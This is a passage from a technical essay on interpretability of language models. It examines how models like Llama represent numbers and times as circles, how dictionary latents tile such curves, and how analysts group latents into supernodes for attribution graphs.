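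Copying in the other direction also worked. With the activation from "6+8=" copied into a month question, the model answered "February". Accuracy was about the same as on unmodified questions for months, and at least 40% for weekdays and hours.

Feucht and colleagues also searched for the circles directly with linear probes. They found the month circle on the name of the month at every stage of the model, but on the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. Their failure to find one earlier is weaker evidence than the patching, because they searched only the five directions of greatest variation and a circle could lie outside them. But with probes trained on plain sums, they found circles of period 2, 5 and 10 at layer 18 in the month, weekday and hour questions.

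They then used those probes to change the total. For "four months after March", whose total is 7, they moved the point on each circle to the angle for 6, which should make the model answer "June". On average this worked for all the tasks, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. It also largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". They take this to suggest that the features at layer 18 don't fully determine what happens in later layers.

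Weekdays fit this pattern less neatly. Patching weekday questions into plain sums gave totals that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. The steering results were most consistent when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this messy and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days. But removing the 28 neurons cuts weekday accuracy from 92% to 41%, so the model does use them for this task.

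The model does contain a month circle, with the period that the question seems to call for. An analyst who stopped at this finding would have described a half turn that the model doesn't perform. Someone reading an attribution graph could make the same mistake by regrouping month latents into a circle and assuming that the edges leaving them represent a rotation. Llama may still use a month circle after the addition, when it converts 14 to February, but Feucht and colleagues did not study that step. They also tested only one model and only questions that count forwards.

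### When a shape belongs to something else

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a visible shape is misleading. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication at the "=" token in the three models from the helix study. For each quantity, such as the carry or the last digit of the answer, they tested whether a probe could find it, whether the activations formed a recognisable shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity itself or came from a related one, and whether changing the shape changed the model's output.

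To answer the third question, they removed the directions of related quantities that they had listed in advance and fitted the shape again. If the evidence for the shape grew stronger, they counted the shape as the quantity's own. Otherwise, they counted it as inherited. Each case was one quantity in one model, task and layer, with the activations prepared in one way. Without any preparation, probes found the quantity in 89% of cases. But in the 1,330 cases where they could test ownership, the shape belonged to the quantity itself only 19% of the time. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

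The figure of 46 overstates the problem. The last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the two factors' last digits, so removing the product of those digits will usually remove the last digit too. Kumar and colleagues say that "inherited" is the expected result there, and they regard their count as conservative. They also found that inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned ones. So an inherited shape can still be part of the computation, but it may be evidence for a different variable from the one an analyst was looking for.

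Kumar and colleagues' results support the helix with a refinement. In all 338 cases where one candidate shape was clearly best, that shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, which combines two circles. But they only changed or removed the directions that a shape occupies and didn't move activations along the shape, so their tests don't show whether the models rotate anything.

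### Other models and dictionaries

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects which geometry is useful. All three models in the helix study read each operand as a single token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the tokenizer determined whether models trained on addition from scratch developed Fourier features. If the answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a remainder (modulo 1,000 in that study), which encourages circular representations.

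*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement in Qwen3-4B when it adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so at each step it has to predict the carry from columns it has not yet written. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. In units of one hundred, these contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1 into the hundreds column.

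In the final layer, the activations form ten groups, one for each output digit, with separate bands inside each group for different carries. Paths of activations with the same column total connect neighbouring groups. The model's errors lie mostly between groups, where the unrounded carry is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model estimates a continuous carry and sometimes rounds it the wrong way. They looked mainly at the final layer, where activations depend heavily on the digit the model is about to write, so earlier layers may not compute with these paths. Still, this task requires a carry, which Haiku's two-digit circuit avoids.

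*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers the closest comparison for dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined three transcoders for layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the criterion that had selected the 28 neurons, and found between 48 and 87 latents in each. These latents covered the same Fourier periods as the neurons, and most had output directions close to those of individual neurons. Removing all 87 latents in the largest set reduced addition accuracy from 94% to 31%, almost as much as removing the neurons did.

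Of those 87 latents, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Removing the 63 alone left accuracy at 75%, and removing the 24 alone had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups did far more damage than the separate results would suggest, so the 24 may carry some of the same information as the 63.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has some weak, roughly periodic latents, but no published study appears to have tested whether latents such as "_6 + _9" write to points on a circle. Haiku might use a lookup table, a set of circles, or a lookup table whose entries are positions on circles. The findings on Llama don't show which, because the two models may add differently and researchers studied them with different dictionaries.

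## Whether the tiles belong to the dictionary or to the model

The toy clock shows how much of a graph can depend on the dictionary. In the earlier example, the model moved 01:30 to 04:30, and a dictionary with latents centred on midnight, 03:00 and so on produced four edges, two of which suggested the wrong sum. Suppose a second dictionary has its eight latents centred on 01:30, 04:30, 07:30 and so on, both before and after the rotation. Only one source latent fires, with an activation of 1. At a threshold of 0.8, which would have given four edges with the first dictionary, only one target latent fires. The graph has a single edge, from 01:30 to 04:30, which correctly suggests adding three hours. For a prompt at 03:00, the first dictionary produces a single edge and the second produces four.

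Both dictionaries reconstruct the circle equally well, so the 45-degree rotation is a fact about the model but the number of edges isn't. However, if the model's own neurons peaked at midnight, 03:00 and so on, the first dictionary would be describing real parts of the model.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

A dictionary doesn't have to tile a curve. Bhalla and colleagues say that a dictionary captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group can have no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle. They call the opposite extreme shattering, where each latent covers its own patch and hardly any fire together. Dilution is between the two. Several latents fire at every point, and the set changes gradually along the curve, so no small group accounts for all of it. The clock's eight latents are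 close to shattering because at most two fire at once.

Sparse training makes it hard to capture a circle, such as the hours of the day. Activations can't be negative, so two latents that point at midnight and 06:00 can reconstruct only the quarter of the circle between them, unless a constant offset shifts the whole circle. Three latents that point eight hours apart can reconstruct all of it while staying active at every hour. But their directions cancel out, so subtracting the same amount from all three activations doesn't change the reconstruction. A sparsity penalty therefore favours lowering the activations until at least one is zero, and each latent ends up covering only part of the circle.

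Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows when the reconstruction is accurate, some group of k latents spans the manifold's k dimensions, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle this limit is 1/3, so a third latent cannot lie in the same plane. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude a tiled circle. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search for the best latents.

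They tested the idea on artificial data with known manifolds. They used eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments) in six versions each, and placed each of the 48 shapes in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a small amount of noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these data points and let between 3 and 25 latents fire at once.

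They measured capture by keeping only the few latents whose decoders best fitted a shape and checking how much of the shape's variation those latents reconstructed. Capture was best when about four latents could fire at once. When fewer could fire, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when more could fire, many redundant latents fired for each point (dilution).

The peak at four doesn't mean that the autoencoder fully captured the shapes. They fill 2.6 dimensions on average, so spanning four of them takes about ten latents at once, and an autoencoder limited to four active latents can't do this for most data points. The latents that fired together formed the clearest groups when about 8 to 16 could fire, which fits the estimate of ten better. The dictionary also had about four times as many latents as it needed to span all 48 shapes, which left plenty for tiles.

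### Dictionaries trained on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance and applied the same test to colours, temperatures, ages, years and other variables. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions in the manifold, so the dictionaries had diluted the manifolds.

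They also found that the borders between tiles depend on the kind of autoencoder. For the days of the week, they coloured each point in the surrounding space by the latent that fired most strongly there. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents divided the space by angle, while those with a standard sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines. The model's activations were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the dictionaries.

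A comparison of whole dictionaries supports this. The decoder directions of different autoencoders matched only weakly. Their activations matched slightly better on random text, but closely on points from a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries share the geometry but not the individual latents.

This is good evidence that tile borders can come from the dictionary, but it concerns autoencoders that describe the residual stream. Transcoders approximate MLP layers, which have neurons that a latent could match, whereas the residual stream has none.

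### Latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied open models with gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of its input x and multiplies them:

activation = σ(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The function σ passes large positive values almost unchanged and mostly blocks negative ones. When the neuron fires strongly, it responds most to the direction w_up + w_gate if its activation is positive and to w_up − w_gate if its activation is negative. One neuron can therefore have two copies in the dictionary, one for each sign.

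Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as a copy if its encoder matches one of these directions and its decoder matches the neuron's output direction, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional space, even the best match among 20,000 random directions would usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

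Copies are a minority of most dictionaries, but they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. They are also common in attribution graphs, mostly in the later layers. The table shows the percentage of copies among the ten most influential latents per token:

| Model | Early third of layers | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 26% | 77% |
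| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 14% | 61% | 47% |

Copies are also more reproducible than other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. In one pair, with about 260,000 latents per transcoder, 89% of the copies had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with about 3% of the other latents. Many of those other latents had barely moved from their random starting directions.

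This contrast depends on the transcoder's rule for which latents fire. The pair above kept the 64 strongest latents on each token. With JumpReLU thresholds, which Anthropic's transcoders also use, about 67,000 latents recurred and only 13,000 were copies. Many stable latents therefore don't match a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them.

A recurring latent may also have moved along the curve. In the two clock dictionaries, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary. All the latents would pass a test with a cut-off of 0.7, although every tile has moved by half the distance between adjacent tiles.

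### Line position in Gemma

To study line breaking, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and plotted tuning curves for latents and neurons in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 20, seven of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks had tuning curves like those of single neurons, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.98.

A similar curve is weak evidence by itself, because there are thousands of neurons to search. The eighth latent's curve had a correlation above 0.7 with those of 462 neurons, none of which matched the latent in weights. One of the other seven also matched its neuron only in its curve. The remaining six of the eight latents each matched a neuron in both curve and weights.

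These eight were the best examples. Across all 34 layers, 142 latents passed a looser test for having a peak, and 27 of them (19%) were copies of neurons. The copies first appeared at layer 18, along with the spiral described earlier. So some tiles in the middle and later layers correspond to units of the model, but the looser test suggests that most do not.

A dictionary can also divide a single neuron into several tiles. At layer 21, two latents had weights matching the same neuron, but their tuning curves peaked at slightly different character counts. A graph with both latents would appear to show two steps where the model has one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this splitting might explain some of the clusters of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

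### Why Haiku's character count is different

The Gemma results are weak evidence about the ten character-count latents in Haiku. Those latents are in layers one and two, and copies of neurons are least common in early layers. Haiku also builds the count mainly with attention heads, which have no neurons. Finally, the latents come from a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several layers at once and in this case has 10 million latents, rather than from a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP.

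Gurnee and colleagues found that the tiling was stable across dictionaries of different sizes. The character-count latents had very similar tuning curves, and as the count rose, the curves widened in the same way in each dictionary. The arrangement of the latents' decoder directions was also fairly consistent. The researchers call the tiling "in some sense canonical".

The character-count latents in Haiku didn't behave like the latents for Michaud and colleagues' plain circle. If they had, a larger dictionary would have used its extra latents for ever finer tiles, and every increase in size would have changed the graph.

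Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes the tiles in place, since a count cannot go below zero. If so, the stability may not extend to circular variables. The toy clock has no starting point, so a dictionary can shift all its tiles by the same amount and reconstruct the circle just as well.

Some splitting did occur, as in the three latents for characters 20 to 45 described earlier. The extra latents seem to respond to additional variables, such as the line's width, instead of dividing the character count more finely. Such splitting would still add edges to a graph, but some differences between those edges would be meaningful.

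The tiles are stable across dictionary sizes, so they aren't accidents of one training run. But the model itself may not divide the count at those places. The dictionaries had similar training objectives and described the same curve, so the same tiles could be the best summary of that curve for any such dictionary, even if no part of the model switches on or off at their borders.

### When the model multiplies

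Some lookup tables may appear in a graph because a transcoder latent, unlike a gated neuron, cannot multiply. This is an inference from the architectures, not an experimental result.

Two gated neurons can compute an exact product. For the versions of σ in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, σ(g) − σ(−g) = g, and therefore

σ(g)u − σ(−g)u = gu

The Clock algorithm adds two angles using four products of their sines and cosines, so eight gated neurons could add any two angles.

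A transcoder has to do this with thresholds. One of its latents could read both circles and fire only when

cos(x − x₀) + cos(y − y₀) > 1.8

The latent fires only when x is within 37 degrees of x₀ and y is within 37 degrees of y₀, so it works like one entry in a table. If x₀ and y₀ can each take eight values, 45 degrees apart, 64 latents cover every combination, with between one and four firing at a time. With sixteen values each, there would be 256 latents, but the model would still use eight neurons and a single rule.

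A transcoder could avoid the table by using the identity

gu = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4

Each square depends on only one sum, so a series of latents with rising thresholds can approximate it. This takes fewer latents than a table, but many of them would fire at once, which a sparsity penalty discourages. Training could therefore plausibly produce a table, but it doesn't have to.

Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B suggests the effect can be small. Of the three transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined at layer 18, the one with the most addition latents had 87, about three for each of the 28 neurons. Another transcoder, with twice as many latents overall, had only 50 for addition. Among the 87, the 63 close copies had an average correlation of 0.78 with their neurons' patterns on the operand grid. One latent can copy this much of a gated neuron because the neuron fires strongly and positively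 only when both readings are high, and a sum with a high threshold has nearly the same requirement.

Only ten of the other 24 latents fired on addition prompts. Their patterns didn't match any single neuron's, but a weighted combination of all 28 neurons could predict them.

The argument about products gives no reason to doubt the lookup table in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues say that the parallelogram constraint also applies to Haiku's neurons, so an intermediate step like "_6 + _9" may be as useful to the model as to the transcoder. It remains unclear whether the transcoder's latent for that step matches a neuron.

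### Reading the edges of a tile

When a tile is a close copy of a neuron, its edges approximate real connections in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this using the Jacobian of the MLP layer, which records how much a small change in each input changes each output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copies alone gave about the same similarity, while the other latents alone gave only about 0.05.

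The incoming edges of a latent depend on its encoder, so this is a reason to trust those edges less when the latent isn't a copy, though it doesn't make the latent meaningless. The Jacobian covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether larger interventions agree with it. They found a prompt on which Gemma used three neurons with mixed meanings to represent "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into latents with a cleaner meaning.

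Replacing the latents with neurons would not remove the fragmentation, because neurons can also tile a variable, as the hue detectors in InceptionV1 do. In the idealised period-5 cluster from the previous section, each neuron was a real step in the computation, but only their five arrows together gave the angle of the sum.

A match with a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron matters much. Removing the peaked neurons in Gemma's later layers had little effect, so an edge from a copy of one of these neurons can describe a real connection that barely affects the line break.

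For tiles that don't match neurons, the combined effect of the family is more reliable than any one edge. For the same prompt, one clock dictionary produces four edges and the other produces one, but in both cases the source latents add up to 01:30 and the rotation carries that point to 04:30. Retraining the dictionary may change which tile supplies most of a target's input, but the rotated point should stay in the same place as long as both dictionaries reconstruct the curve well.

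## Regrouping tiled latents by hand and by algorithm

When several latents have the same role, an analyst can merge them into a single node and redraw the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call such a group a supernode, and every box in their simplified diagrams is one. Merging works well for latents that mean nearly the same thing. Merging tiles also simplifies the graph, but it can discard the number that describes the operation.

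### How researchers form supernodes

In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three latents fire on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt. The three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as a unit.

Researchers who group latents by hand into supernodes have no fixed rule for doing so. Depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism, they group latents that fire in similar contexts, affect the output in similar ways or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Members can also respond to unrelated text. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode includes a latent that fires more strongly on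 the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

The researchers also tried to automate the grouping by clustering latents on their decoder vectors or on the graph's table of edges. They report that "no automated method was sufficient" for the range of groups they needed. Grouping by hand is labour-intensive, and they think it probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their groups are, leaving readers to judge.

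The number of latents in a supernode also affects the results of experiments on it. In the acronym graph, the "say D_" supernode has six latents and "say _A" has only one. Reversing the sign of "say _A" barely changed the answer, and the researchers had to multiply its activation by −5 to see an effect. This is partly because "say _A" acts on the answer through other latents, and partly because it contains only one latent, a number that depends on how finely the dictionary divided the concept.

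Dictionaries can produce similar latents for several reasons. They can split concepts more finely than the analyst needs, as with the "say during" latents, which became more specific as the dictionary grew. Specific latents can also take over cases from a general one. For example, the general latent might fire for every American city except New York and Los Angeles, and an analyst would have to add the latents for those two cities to recover the whole concept.

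Models also write the same information in several layers, as with the chain of Copenhagen latents. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially from layer to layer. Because each layer rescales its input, earlier information becomes weaker unless later layers write it again.

Merging repeated latents loses little, since they all carry the same information. Merging the "say during" latents loses the context that distinguishes them, which may not matter for the prompt. Merging tiles loses the variable's value, which is usually what the analyst wants to follow in a circuit that adds or compares values.

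### What one edge between two groups loses

The toy clock shows exactly what we lose by merging latents. On the prompt for 01:30, a circuit that adds three hours has four edges, with strengths of 0.54, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.54. If we merge the two active sources into one node and the two active targets into another, a single edge with a strength of about 1.85 replaces all four.

Now suppose the model adds six hours. The result is 07:30, which activates the targets for 06:00 and 09:00. The four edges have the same strengths as before, so the total is again 1.85. Every rotation by a multiple of 45 degrees gives this same grouped edge, including adding nine hours, twelve, or none.

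Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average in place of a plain sum:

edge(S→T) = Σ_t f_t Σ_s A′(s→t) / Σ_t f_t

Here s runs over the latents in the source group and t over those in the target group, A′ holds the edge strengths, and f_t gives more weight to targets that receive more of their input from outside their own group. In the clock, each active target receives 0.92 from the source group at every angle, so the average is 0.92 whatever the weights. If we first rescale the edges so that each latent's inputs add up to 1, the average is 1 at every angle.

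The grouped edge varies with where the time falls relative to the tile centres. At 01:30, which lies between two centres, the total is 1.85. At 03:00, which lies exactly on a centre, one source and one target fire with a threshold of 0.8, and the total drops to 1, although the model is still adding three hours.

Averaging over all prompts doesn't help. The virtual weights into any target are a cosine sampled at eight evenly spaced points, so they sum to zero. A diagram of the average weights between the two families would therefore show no connection, even though the first family completely determines the second. If we discard the negative weights, the three positive weights into each target sum to 2.41 for every rotation by a multiple of 45 degrees.

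The rule that members should push later nodes in the same direction also causes trouble. It holds for midnight and 03:00, the two latents active at 01:30, because neighbouring tiles never have weights of opposite sign to the same target. But it fails for the whole family, because each target has three positive and three negative sources. An analyst who follows the rule will therefore make different supernodes for different times of day, grouping midnight with 03:00 at 01:30 and noon with 15:00 at 13:30. Ameisen and colleagues mention this as a general problem with hand-made groups, since different members may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises.

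Interventions on a supernode can also mislead when its members are tiles. The usual test multiplies all the activations in the group by −1, which is meant to suppress what the group represents. On the clock, this instead moves the point from 01:30 to the opposite side of the circle, 13:30, so the model would answer 16:30. Doubling the activations doesn't change the time, because it only makes the arrow longer. Moving the time to 04:30 requires turning the midnight latent off and the 06:00 latent on, which no single multiplier for the group can do.

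Keeping the latents in order preserves the angle. The analyst can treat each active latent as an arrow at its own angle, scaled by its activation, and add the arrows within each family. The sources then point at 22.5 degrees and the targets at 67.5 degrees, which gives the 45-degree rotation. Alternatively, the analyst can sort both families by time and average the weights for each difference in hours. This reduces the 64 weights to eight averages, which peak at a difference of three hours.

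Both methods require knowing which time each latent represents, and the weights alone don't determine this. The matrix for adding nine hours is the matrix for adding three hours with its columns shifted by two places, so the two would be indistinguishable if someone shuffled the targets and removed their labels. An analyst could still work out from the weights that each family forms a circle and which latents are neighbours. But matching the circles to each other requires tuning curves for both families, plotted against the same variable.

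### Families of curve detectors

Researchers studying vision models had already met this problem. In the Circuits thread, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021, Olah and colleagues described the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which excite or inhibit curve detectors in later layers depending on their relative orientation.

Grouping each layer's curve detectors into one supernode, with a single edge between the two supernodes, would mix excitation with inhibition. Olah and colleagues instead kept the orientations separate and simplified the circuit using the symmetry of the weights, which they call equivariance. With ten orientations in each layer, ten numbers can represent 100 weights, and an analyst who understands the inputs to one detector can rotate that explanation to get the other nine. Real weights are only roughly symmetric, so the ten numbers approximate the 100 weights.

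Gurnee and colleagues compare the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku to these curve detectors, since both tile a continuous variable. The curve detectors were easier to sort because anyone can see which way a curve in a picture points, and it is easy to rotate the picture and measure the response again. To sort latents in a language model, researchers have to find a variable in the text that corresponds to orientation and then produce text in which it varies.

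### The manual procedure for line breaking

The line-breaking study is the fullest example of how to do this. Its procedure can be written as six steps:

1. **Find the variable.** The researchers deliberately began without an attribution graph, as a test of whether latents were useful. One of the probes that failed looked for a fusion of the current token's position and the line width. The graph for the aluminum prompt then pointed them to the character count as a variable of its own.
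2. **Find the comparison.** QK attributions paired count latents with width latents, which was the clue that some heads compare the two quantities.
3. **Write text that varies the variable.** They rewrapped prose at 28 different widths, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit.
4. **Plot tuning curves.** For each latent in the dictionary, they averaged the activation over all tokens with the same character count, and they kept the ten latents with smooth curves that varied strongly.
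5. **Recover the curve.** They averaged the model's own activations in the same way, ran PCA on the averages and checked that the ten latents could reconstruct the curve.
6. **Apply the heads' weights to the curve.** They passed the vectors for counts and widths through a head's query and key matrices to see which ones lined up.

The third step supplies examples with varying widths, because the count can't be separated from the remaining space in text with a single width.

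Averaging is useful for a similar reason. Tokens with a count of 40 vary widely in meaning, but averaging enough of them mostly cancels those differences and leaves what the tokens share. The averages come from the model, not the dictionary, so a different dictionary would give the same curve. By the last step, the analyst no longer needs the latents and can compare heads without listing pairs of tiles.

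Gurnee and colleagues used the latents to get oriented, the six-dimensional subspace for interventions, the curve to understand how the model builds and compares counts, and 150 separate probes to analyse the heads' matrices. Regrouping latents this way means moving between several descriptions of one object, which is part of why it takes researchers so much time.

The procedure also depends on labels. Steps three to five are possible only because a short program can count the characters since the last newline, and many variables have no such program. Bhalla and colleagues needed 1,000 examples from an existing data set to study formality, and they had GPT-5 produce additional examples for political bias. If nobody has thought of a variable, there are no labels to sort by, so an automatic method would have to find the family from the latents themselves.

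### Grouping by co-activation

Bhalla and colleagues look for families by asking which latents affect each other's chances of firing. They ignore how strongly a latent fires and record only s_i = 1 if it is on and s_i = −1 if it is off. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field h_i accounts for how often latent i fires on its own. The coupling J_ij is positive if two latents tend to be on together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. It is zero when the two are independent given the states of all the others.

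That last property is the reason for using couplings instead of counting how often latents fire together. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for any mention of a time and another for meetings. These two and the 15:00 latent will often fire with one another, so a raw count would link all three. The Ising model can give the 15:00 and meeting latents a coupling near zero, because the general time latent accounts for the link between them.

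After fitting the couplings, the researchers take their absolute values and apply the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into strongly linked groups. They then run PCA on each group's activations and keep the group if a few directions explain much more of the variance than the rest. Latents that jointly span a curve fire together, while latents that cover separate patches of it exclude each other. Both kinds of dependence suggest that the latents belong to one family, and taking absolute values lets the algorithm use both.

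This should work on the clock example, though the calculation is mine and not the paper's. If all hours are equally common, each of the eight latents is on a quarter of the time. When the midnight latent is on, the 03:00 latent is on half the time and the noon latent is never on. We would therefore expect positive couplings for the 8 neighbouring pairs and negative couplings for the other 20.

Bhalla and colleagues also classify a family by averaging the signs over all its pairs. An average of +1 means the latents in every pair cooperate, and −1 means they exclude each other. A small family near +1 has captured its manifold, a large family near −1 has shattered it, and a large family with mixed signs has diluted it. The clock would score (8 − 20)/28, or about −0.43, which counts as shattering or dilution depending on the cut-off.

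The negative couplings would be hard to detect in ordinary text. Suppose one token in 1,000 mentions a time, so each clock latent fires on one token in 4,000. In a million tokens, neighbouring latents would fire together about 125 times. Two unrelated latents that fire this rarely would fire together by chance only once in 16 million tokens, so we couldn't conclude that midnight and noon exclude each other just because they never fire together in this sample. We would need far more text, or text selected for mentions of time.

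The positive couplings may be enough to regroup the eight latents, because they join them in a ring. But Louvain can cut a ring into arcs, because it scores a division by comparing the links inside each group with the number expected by chance. In a network of only the eight clock latents and their eight neighbour links, three arcs score 0.28 and the whole ring scores 0. If the network also contains more than eight equally strong links elsewhere, keeping the ring whole scores higher than cutting it. A full dictionary has plenty of other links, though Louvain might still split a very long chain of tiles.

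Bhalla and colleagues tested whether five similarity measures could separate three sets of latents, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is on when another is) worked best. The correlation between activation strengths failed, and so did the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the circle of weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. The test covered only nine latents, which the researchers had already selected using labelled data.

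Their full pipeline is a better test. On a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 latents, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given those concepts in advance. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. An analyst using the manual procedure would have had to think of that variable first.

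The method is weakest on the kind of dictionary that researchers have in practice. When a dictionary dilutes a curve, the couplings inside the family have mixed signs and no longer form a clear community, and many latents respond to more than one variable. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround and would prefer dictionaries that treat curves as basic units. Their five kinds of autoencoder included the Matryoshka type, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that this type might help with latents that are too specific. Levels of detail may well help with a concept like "American cities", but for a circle, a coarser level would only provide fewer and wider tiles.

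### Grouping by attribution profile

Co-activation statistics depend only on when latents fire, but a circuit analyst may care more about what caused them to fire and what effects they had. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by these two properties. It applies this method to circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the method would also work on latents.

For each prompt, the method computes two lists of numbers for every unit. The input list contains each input token's contribution to the unit's activation, and the output list contains the unit's contribution to the score of each likely next token. To compare two units, the method takes the cosine similarity a of their input lists and c of their output lists, replaces negative similarities with zero, and computes the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c). It then averages the result over all prompts on which both units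 appear in the circuit.

The harmonic mean is low whenever either similarity is low. Two neurons with identical inputs (a = 1) but different outputs (c = 0.2) score 0.33, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.6. Arora and colleagues wanted a low score in such cases because they often saw neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions. Spectral clustering then divides the units into groups, and the researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

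They tested the groups on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs inside a group had completely opposed effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and distinct groups, they scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

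Some groups had clear causal effects, but most had little effect when switched off alone. Switching off a group that the system labelled "Dallas Texas", for example, reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The method therefore finds useful supernodes for a circuit made of separate concepts, without a human sorting the neurons.

Neighbouring tiles would count as similar under this measure. For example, if the time 01:30 is a single token, the midnight and 03:00 latents both get their activation from it, so a = 1. If the possible answers are spaced evenly round the clock, the similarity of the latents' output lists is the cosine of 45 degrees, so c = 0.71 and the combined score is 0.83. If the circuit covers only the few likeliest answers, as in Arora and colleagues' tests, the score is close to 1 because those answers lie close together.

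Midnight and noon would score 0, because the method gives no similarity to pairs that are never active on the same prompt. The family is again a ring of neighbours, but this time the analyst also chooses the number of groups, which partly determines whether the ring stays in one group.

Keeping it whole would go against the method's purpose. Arora and colleagues want groups that a researcher can strengthen or weaken as a unit, and they count opposed effects within a group as a fault. The midnight and noon latents have exactly opposite effects on every answer, so it makes sense to separate them for steering, even though they belong together when the goal is to recover a rotation.

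### Grouping by label

A simpler approach is to describe each latent in words and merge those with the same description. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, outlines one version. The method keeps the most influential nodes in an attribution graph and generates short prompts that each isolate a concept. It measures every latent's activation on these prompts, then applies hand-set thresholds to the pattern of activations to assign the latent a role and a label. Latents with matching labels become a supernode.

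The outcome for tiles would depend on the probes. With one probe for each hour, the clock latents would probably get labels such as "midnight" and "03:00", and the method would leave them as eight separate nodes. If the probes only distinguished times from other things, all eight might be labeled "time of day" and form one group, but in no particular order. With the hourly probes, the method would collect something very close to the tuning curves an analyst needs to order the latents, then discard them when it reduced each one to a label.

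In Arora and colleagues' system, language models label the groups after clustering. One model proposes a description of a group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. On eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, the model's descriptions of what activates a group were about as accurate as a human expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). Its descriptions of how a group affects the output were more accurate than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). The researchers kept the best of the model's 20 attempts, which gave it an advantage.

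These were groups like "Texas" and "say a capital", which a phrase can describe well. It is harder to group latents using a language model's annotations when the latents differ only in range. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations are typically "much too coarse" to account for how strongly latents fire. Even in addition, they found it hard to distinguish low-precision latents of different scales by reading text examples. A language model given the same examples could easily label them all "numbers", which would merge latents for the last digit with latents for rough size, even though the two belong to separate paths in Haiku's addition circuit.

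Grouping latents by matching their labels would also split up families like the line-position latents in open models, whose automatic labels often missed their shared role.

### Putting the order back

The table compares the numerical measures on the toy clock, where all hours are equally common. The Ising row lists the expected signs, assuming there is enough text about times.

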